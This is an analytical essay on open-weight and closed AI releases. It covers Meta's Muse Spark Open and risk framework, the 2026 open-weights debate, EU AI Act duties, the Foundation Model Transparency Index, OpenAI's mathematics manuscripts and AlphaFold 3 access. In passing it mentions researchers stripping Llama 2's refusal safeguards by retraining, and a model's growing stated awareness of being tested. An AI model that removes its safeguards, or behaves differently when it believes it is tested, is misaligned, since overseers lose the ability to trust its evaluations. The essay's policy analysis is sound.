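
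Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model to date, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on a coding test on which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 85, though it did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools. Someone looking for an open model to write malicious code already had a strong alternative, so Meta's release probably added little risk there, but the coding scores don't show whether the same is true for biology.

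The licence mainly protects Meta's revenue. According to Financial Express, a company needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model through an API if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over the previous 12 months. Smaller businesses and researchers don't need one, and anyone may distil the model into smaller ones. By contrast, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses licences that let anyone host and sell its models.

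Wang told Bloomberg that security and performance are the reasons Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, TechCentral.ie reported. The security reason is plausible, but outsiders have little to check it against because Meta had published no performance data for Wonder. Wang also said he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed it, so his security concern seems to be more about what the strongest models can do than about which country gets the weaker ones.

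### Meta's own rules for release

Meta revised its rules for dangerous models on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff test a model before adding safeguards and rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The ratings cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. A model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that might end in catastrophe.

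The revision covers more models than Meta's first version, from February 2025, which relied mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. But it also changed the prescribed response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now release a high-risk model if it shows that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

This is much harder to show for open weights. When Meta tests a hosted model, it considers attackers who can only send prompts. Before an open release, it must also consider people who can retrain the model, so it trains the model on dangerous skills itself to estimate how capable they could make it. Safeguards that rely on the model refusing requests would probably fail this test, because researchers cheaply removed them from Llama 2. The framework therefore gives Meta a reason to keep its strongest models closed, but doesn't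 forbid it to open them.

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles. If a model solves fewer than 75% of them within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Ten attempts make a large difference. If a model has the same chance p of solving a puzzle each time, its chance of at least one success is:

P(success within 10 attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. A model that crosses the threshold gets a provisional high rating, and Meta will not deploy it until it has completed harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off alarms.

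Meta's example criterion for biology is looser. It says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time under attack. A model could meet that criterion and still give unsafe answers to 60% of an attacker's questions. These rates also poorly predict how a downloaded model will behave after someone retrains it.

Meta's baseline is stricter than the NTIA's. Meta's framework covers outcomes that people could not achieve using existing tools but not general-purpose AI. A rival's release of an equally dangerous model therefore does not in itself justify releasing another, and this keeps each release from raising the baseline for the next.

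The weak point is that Wang, the chief AI officer, is responsible for making Muse competitive and also has the final say on whether it is safe. Either he or the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises, can approve a release. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. This is a real check on Wang but a weaker one on Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes that elect the board.

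### The argument of July and August 2026

The public dispute that summer began with Kimi K3, which approached the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models by distillation.

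Meta was among the 25 original signatories of the July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer cannot control weights after release, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few closed companies can. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

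Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or prevent an authoritarian government from training a model in secret. He supported tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The testing requirement would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

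The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, and Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter. They differ over when evidence is required. The signatories want restrictions to come after harm is demonstrated, which is too late for weights that people have already downloaded. Amodei wants models tested before release. Those tests could still keep the most capable models closed if no safeguard survived retraining, so his proposal might restrict the strongest open models without banning all open-weight releases.

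They also disagree about who gains more from wide access. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more as defenders. In his main example, from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a good objection to a general claim that openness favours defenders, but it is a prediction that he doesn't support with measurements. He says testing should settle the question. His scheme would be difficult to carry out because it would have to be global to work and would need China's cooperation.

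On 10 August, Zuckerberg argued in a long manifesto, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had an AI that was far better at hacking than any human, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would all use it to repair their systems. He cited Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to fix vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. He thought the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

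Most of this is an argument for wide access, which a free chatbot provides without anyone downloading weights. Meta can therefore keep Wonder closed without contradicting the manifesto outright. But Meta can also change, filter or withdraw a hosted model that everyone depends on, which is the concentration of power Zuckerberg warns about. He promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

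The cybersecurity example does not carry over easily to biology, because people cannot patch their bodies as they patch software. Zuckerberg acknowledged the risk and proposed controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He wrote that if harmful cases emerged, "then we should adjust our strategy", though Meta could apply any change only to future releases and not to the weights it had already published.

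All of them were arguing for their own commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. Meta can pay for its models with advertising, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on charging for theirs. Zuckerberg also asked for lighter restrictions on training data and defended distillation, both of which would help a company trying to catch up. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right that open-source AI matters.

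Anthropic's stake is just as direct. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected that revenue. But he supports a crackdown on distillation, which would also protect Anthropic by making its models harder to imitate.

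### Why Europe's exemption stops at the frontier

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

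The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For the largest Llama 3.1, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives:

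6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate uses only the active parameters. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion of these, so it would exceed the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens.

Legislators gave two reasons for the cut-off in the Act's preamble. Publishing a model makes it more transparent, but transparency does not make a dangerous model safe. A model is also harder to fix once its weights are public. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. According to TechCentral.ie, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties.

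Muse Spark Open might not qualify even if it fell below the threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it does not consider a licence free and open-source if some commercial users need separate permission. Meta's $20 million rule appears to impose such a condition, while Muse Glimmer's Apache licence does not. Publishing a frontier model's weights therefore brings no exemption under Article 53, and it makes the remaining duties harder to meet because the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies.

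## What closed laboratories disclose, from GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after Meta began sharing LLaMA with approved researchers. OpenAI kept the weights closed, as it had at first with the largest version of GPT-2, but this time it also withheld most details of how it had made the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the usual neural network design for large language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public data and data licensed from other companies, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The company gave no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method. It cited competition and safety as reasons but didn't explain which applied to which item.

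Even the technical findings that OpenAI did publish were hard to check. It reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It did this by fitting a curve to the smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was added. OpenAI's graph gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code. Readers could learn that such forecasts are possible, but they could not work out how much computation GPT-4's training used or repeat the forecast.

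Outsiders had to guess the model's size and the amount of training data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined the curve with earlier research to estimate roughly 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. That token count would have been 20 times the largest training set reported until then, and the estimate depends on the assumption that code and ordinary language are about equally hard to predict.

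### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure this kind of secrecy. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, cited OpenAI as an example of how the industry was becoming less transparent.

The latest edition comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, who scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the company discloses the size of its training data. A company gets one point for each sufficient disclosure, so its score is:

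score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀, where each xᵢ is 0 or 1

Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct, and all points count equally, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for revealing how much computation it used.

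The table shows the share of available points that five companies earned on selected topics. It covers their flagship models as of May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs.

| Topic (number of questions) | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 | Meta Llama 4 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| How the company acquired its data (12) | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
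| Size and contents of the data (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Computation and its environmental cost (9) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| Model size, architecture and related facts (4) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Risks and risk tests (5) | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards added in training (5) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Usage data (5) | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Two years after GPT-4, OpenAI and Anthropic still withheld almost everything on the 2023 list. Neither disclosed its model's size or architecture, the amount of training data or the computation used. Nine of the 13 companies named the firm that supplied their computing power, but these two did not.

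OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about risks. Both published risk test results when they released their models, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and reported how well their safeguards worked. Google and Meta did none of these things. System cards can therefore contain findings that a company might prefer to hide, such as the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

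Anthropic earned nearly every point that OpenAI did, and several more. For example, it published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and disclosed how outside researchers can get free API credits. OpenAI scored higher on only two questions, one about rewards for reporting flaws and the other about how long it keeps users' data.

### Open weights without transparency

IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in any edition. It was the only company to release code that lets others train and run its flagship model, and it answered every question about its data. Wan and colleagues score only companies, which excludes non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI, so IBM is the closest the Index has to a fully open developer.

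Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) directly awards a company only one point for publishing weights. Publishing them also lets researchers measure a model's size and architecture, so the company has little reason to hide those details. But the weights don't reveal a list of training sources or how many people use the model. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but among those five, IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. DeepSeek scored 32. Alibaba scored 26 and earned no points for disclosing risks or safeguards.

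A company can also be transparent while keeping its weights closed. Writer, whose model is closed, finished in the top three. It disclosed how much computation, energy and water it used, and put the cost of its model at around $7 million to $8 million. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, so the type of customer may matter more than whether the weights are public.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Among the six companies scored all three times, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

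Some of this fall reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged from 2024 and wrote 55 new ones, often to stop companies earning points for vague answers. Fewer companies also cooperated. Anthropic did not submit a report in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public documents. Because the test changed, rankings are a better guide than raw scores, and Meta fell from first to last of the six while still publishing its weights. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

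### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Customers can at least use the models that system cards describe. On 6 October 2026, however, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results.

Besides the manuscripts, OpenAI published computer-checkable proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It also estimated the computation used and said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. It summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI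 did not publish the prompts or name the model. OpenAI's own advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose both, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

The computer-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run the check on their own machine, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so this evidence is about as independent of the developer as evidence can be.

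A Lean check confirms only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. The correct formal statement is that for every number n, such a pair lies above n. If she types "for some n" instead, a trivial proof passes the check, because 3 and 5 lie above 2. People still have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper.

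This problem arose with OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI released it in September with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians may therefore have a valid proof and a paper that explains a different one.

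For results without a Lean proof, experts have to read the manuscripts. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to verify research-level proofs without expert review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding errors takes time and expertise but doesn't require access to the model.

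Readers can't work out the model's success rate from what OpenAI published. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family may answer several problems, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had the same gap. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results had complete Lean proofs, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

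Outsiders also cannot check how much people helped. OpenAI says most of the October results followed one fixed procedure and used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on average. It listed exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up a person edited. Some questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. The full prompts and logs would help settle this.

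Outsiders can partly check whether a model's result is original. According to Scientific American, mathematicians traced the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra model to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019 because they knew the literature. They could not have traced it to unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Neither a Lean proof nor the finished paper can resolve that dispute, and OpenAI holds the training data and access records.

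On 26 October OpenAI disclosed even less about another famous problem. It announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe the universe, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This may prevent another embarrassing withdrawal, but other mathematicians cannot check the proof until it is released.

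### Findings about the inside of Claude

Anthropic's research on its own models raises a harder problem, because the models being studied are themselves secret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) argues that language models have something that works like the brain's "global workspace". According to the neuroscience theory of that name, a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic.

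The team built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that it measures how each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. In simplified form, each entry is:

J̄ᵢⱼ = average over contexts of ∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ

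Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much output yᵢ changes, on average, when activation hⱼ changes slightly. They report that the concepts they found this way have all five properties they would expect of a global workspace. Calculating these effects requires white-box access.

Outsiders can apply the published method to other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the lens and reproduces a small example on an open model. This is useful evidence that the lens works on models other than Claude, but the example does not test all five properties. Even a full replication on open weights would mainly support the general claim about language models. If it failed, Anthropic could reply that Claude is larger or trained differently, and no outsider could rule that out. Devbunova's objection to the test-awareness probes was stronger because she could run her own probe on an open-weight model.

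Anthropic did invite outside criticism. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, a co-author of Anthropic's report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, and they mark the passages about findings that came after their first draft. Critics who can influence a study before publication may improve it more than reviewers of a finished paper. But Anthropic chose these critics, and they relied on what it told them rather than running their own experiments.

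### What secrecy protects, item by item

OpenAI's two reasons from 2023 concern attackers, who want to misuse or steal the existing model, and competitors, who want to build one as good. The table describes what each group could do with the facts that closed laboratories withhold.

| Withheld fact | Use to an attacker | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Slight: helps a thief plan for the size of the files, or an attacker choose a similar open model to practise on | Considerable |
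| Hardware, computation and cost | Almost none | Considerable: shows what such a model takes |
| Size, languages and general sources of the data | Almost none | Considerable |
| Exact list of dangerous material removed from the data | Considerable: shows what to add back after a theft | Slight |
| Detailed training method | Slight for misusing the existing model, considerable for building another | Considerable |
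| Exact rules of the safeguards | Considerable: shows what to avoid triggering | Some |
| Prompts and failed problems in mathematics | Almost none | Some |

The safety argument for withholding information is strongest for the training method, because a competitor may also be an attacker. A hostile government, for example, could use a detailed description of the method to build its own model without safeguards. Gokaslan and Cohen showed with GPT-2 that a published description can be enough to rebuild the training data. But the argument doesn't extend to every number, since knowing how much computation a model took does not tell anyone how to train it.

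Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their weights from theft, although this might seem the most sensitive subject of all. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that a description at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

OpenAI and Anthropic earned 80% of the points for safeguards and none for computation, even though careless detail about safeguards could help an attacker and detail about computation hardly could. Competition explains this pattern better than safety does, although the points for safeguards required general descriptions and test results, not the exact rules of a filter.

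Lawsuits are a third reason for secrecy, which OpenAI did not mention in 2023. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from revealing their training data, since a list of sources could help the next plaintiff. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. IBM still disclosed its data sources, including licensed data, but it had less to lose than a company that has spent far more on a frontier model, since it estimated the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million.

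## AlphaFold 3: a published result without its code

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, presented AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They claimed that the model predicted molecular structures much more accurately than existing tools. Mathematicians could check many of OpenAI's proofs without the model that wrote them, but biologists needed to run AlphaFold 3 on new molecules to test this claim properly. The companies published neither its code nor its weights.

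The previous version, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, which are molecules that attach to proteins. Many drugs work this way, so chemists hoped to use the model to find promising compounds. But it sometimes hallucinates or gets a molecule's handedness wrong, according to Scimex's *Google AI Alphafold 3 could supercharge biological research and drug discovery*. Even a correct structure doesn't show whether a drug would be toxic or survive in the bloodstream, as the chemist Derek Lowe cautioned in a post quoted in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

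Biologists also wanted to modify the model, which nobody can do through a website. They had learned a lot by modifying AlphaFold 2, whose code and weights anyone could download. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and his colleagues had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, a version they could retrain. When they trained it only on alpha helices, a coiled shape common in proteins, it could still predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, which are flatter. This suggests that the system learns some general rules of folding rather than just memorising familiar shapes.

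### A server in place of code

*Nature* published pseudocode, an outline of the model's algorithms that a computer cannot run. DeepMind also opened a free web server for non-commercial research. It allowed each user 10 predictions a day at first and 20 later. A cell biologist interested in a few proteins could work within that limit, but a study of 1,000 protein pairs would take 50 days even at the higher rate. Users also had to choose ligands from a fixed list. They could not try new drug-like molecules, so they could not test one of the paper's central claims.

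Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but never received it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, but they published the revised paper without showing it to him. He and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wanted *Nature* to enforce its rules on giving code to reviewers and readers, whoever the authors were. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company gaining the prestige of a scientific paper for results that nobody else could reproduce. They also expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months.

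More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May. Soon after the first 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts that authors cannot always release their code, that editors consider biosecurity and ethics among other factors, and that pseudocode can help others reproduce the work. In an editorial, *Nature* added that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies.

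This defence has some merit. The pseudocode gave AlQuraishi's group enough to start rebuilding AlphaFold 3 immediately, whereas OpenAI had published almost nothing that would help anyone rebuild GPT-4. But readers take publication in *Nature* as a sign that reviewers have examined the evidence, and reviewers who cannot run a program cannot check how accurate it is. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, suggested that DeepMind could have kept the paper as a preprint, without peer review, until it was ready to release the code. Other scientists would have learned just as much, and nobody would have assumed that reviewers had tested the model.

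### Commerce and biosecurity

DeepMind's stated reason was commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. The server's limits fit this explanation, since they ruled out commercial users and new drug-like molecules while Isomorphic used the model for its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

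Skipper's comments suggested that biosecurity was a second reason, but DeepMind's assessment does not support this. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) report in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts during AlphaFold's development, in fields ranging from virology to national security. It also compared the model with resources that were already public, such as the Protein Data Bank, whose approximately 200,000 structures include proteins from viruses and other pathogens. DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure predictors, and that it could release the model safely.

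Part of the argument is that AlphaFold predicts the structure of a molecule someone already has in mind and does not design new ones. This is reasonable, although people can use a structure predictor to check designs from other programs. The comparison with existing tools is harder to assess. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* called the company's server the most accurate tool in the world for predicting how proteins interact with other molecules. Greater accuracy need not make a tool more dangerous, but Griffin and colleagues describe no experiment that measured whether it would help an attacker.

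DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the server. It presented this as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models.

DeepMind had a safety concern about an earlier model, AlphaMissense, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. In September 2023, it published the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson argued that *Nature* should have demanded the same for AlphaFold 3. Scientists could then have inspected the method, but anyone who wanted to run the model would have had to train a copy first.

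### Weights on application

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper, and began accepting applications for the weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the terms allowed only non-commercial use by, or on behalf of, organisations such as universities, research institutes, news organisations and government bodies.

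Applicants give their name, country and organisation on Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, and link to a web page confirming that the organisation exists. Access is granted "at Google's sole discretion", and Google aims to reply within two or three business days. There seems to be no public count of applications granted or refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting stops many people or is mostly a formality. Boston University warns its researchers that its computing staff cannot intervene if DeepMind rejects them.

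Successful applicants may not use the weights or the model's predictions for any commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company. They may share the weights only within their organisation, and they may not use predictions to train a similar model. In its *AlphaFold 3* guide, Monash University advises researchers to seek legal advice if their project might have commercial interests. That could deter university laboratories that work with drug companies, even though the scheme mainly serves university laboratories.

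Google puts a unique identifier in each copy of the weights, which should help it trace a leaked file to a particular application. This gives approved users a good reason to keep their copies private, but Google could not recall a leaked copy, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. The main conditions on the form restrict commercial use, copying and the training of rival models, and none concerns dangerous biology. This is further evidence that the scheme mainly protects a business.

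Goddard (2024) noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that the code was at first also limited to non-commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code repository is now under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although the request form still lists the older, non-commercial one. The new licence is of limited use to a company without the weights, which would have to train its own.

### How long the exclusivity lasted

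Other developers built similar models without waiting for DeepMind to release its code. Chai Discovery, a US startup, released one called Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. Companies could use it free through a website, but the licence for downloaded copies at first barred commercial use. On PoseBusters, which tests predictions of how ligands bind to proteins, Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77%, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. It had to take the AlphaFold 3 figure from DeepMind's paper because outsiders could not yet run that model on the test molecules.

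Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November 2024, days after DeepMind opened applications for AlphaFold 3's weights. They published Boltz-1's weights and training code under a licence that allows commercial use, and they too reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built another reproduction called Protenix. The developers made these comparisons themselves, so the results are better evidence that the models performed similarly than that any one of them was best.

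DeepMind's exclusivity therefore lasted four months at most, and after about six months companies had an alternative they could download and modify. By the time academics could apply for AlphaFold 3's weights, they had other models to choose from.

AlQuraishi's group took longer but released more. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies helped the OpenFold project obtain millions of dollars' worth of computing power because they did not want to depend on Google. In return, the companies influence its research priorities and get early access to its models, which OpenFold then publishes for everyone with the training data and source code. DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 gave these potential customers another reason to fund a competitor. In January 2026, about 20 months after DeepMind's paper, SandboxAQ (2026), a company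 that sells drug discovery tools, described OpenFold3 as fully open source and available to all researchers.

The new model also made the scientific evidence easier to examine. Stephanie Wankowicz, the first author of the protest letter, said in the Science News article *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that a computational product is hard to evaluate without seeing the raw information.

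### Access to biological models in 2026

According to Google Cloud's *AlphaFold 3* documentation, companies can now request access to the model as customers and run it on Google's computers with ligands they choose.

| Way to use AlphaFold 3 | Who can use it | Ligands | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Individual users, with a limit on daily predictions | Limited list | No |
| Downloaded weights | Approved users at non-commercial organisations | User's choice | No |
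| Google Cloud | Approved customers with suitable hardware | User's choice | Yes |

Isomorphic has built a newer system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, and uses it daily in its own research. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports the company's claim that the system is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on protein-ligand structures that differ significantly from the training data. Isomorphic published a technical report, but scientists who want to test the claim have no public version to run, which leaves them worse off than in May 2024, when they could at least use AlphaFold 3 through a server.

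Google's access rules differ from one biological model to another. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* also let the company decide which organisations get the weights of AlphaGenome, a model that helps researchers interpret DNA. But on 17 November 2026 Google stopped requiring cloud customers to apply before using the model, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google also offers wider access to scientists it selects, and Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026) reported that the offer includes AlphaFold 3. Academics could already apply for AlphaFold 3, so the offer may matter more for the other models.

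In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) and Isomorphic announced a joint approach to preventing misuse of their models and preparing for outbreaks. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company would not launch a model that reached a "critical capability level" without appropriate safeguards, and that it had not reached that level, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. This promise is stricter than anything in AlphaFold 3's request form, but DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached the level.

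### What the applications protected

Academics at recognised institutions gained the most from the application scheme. They could run AlphaFold 3 on their own machines without a daily limit, try new molecules and study the model's internals. Startups and independent researchers could not get the weights, although nothing suggests that they are more dangerous than academics, and a person's employer is weak evidence of good intentions. Checks at a later stage may be more useful. Griffin and colleagues mention a consortium of gene synthesis companies that screens customers' orders for DNA, which an attacker would usually need to make a designed protein.

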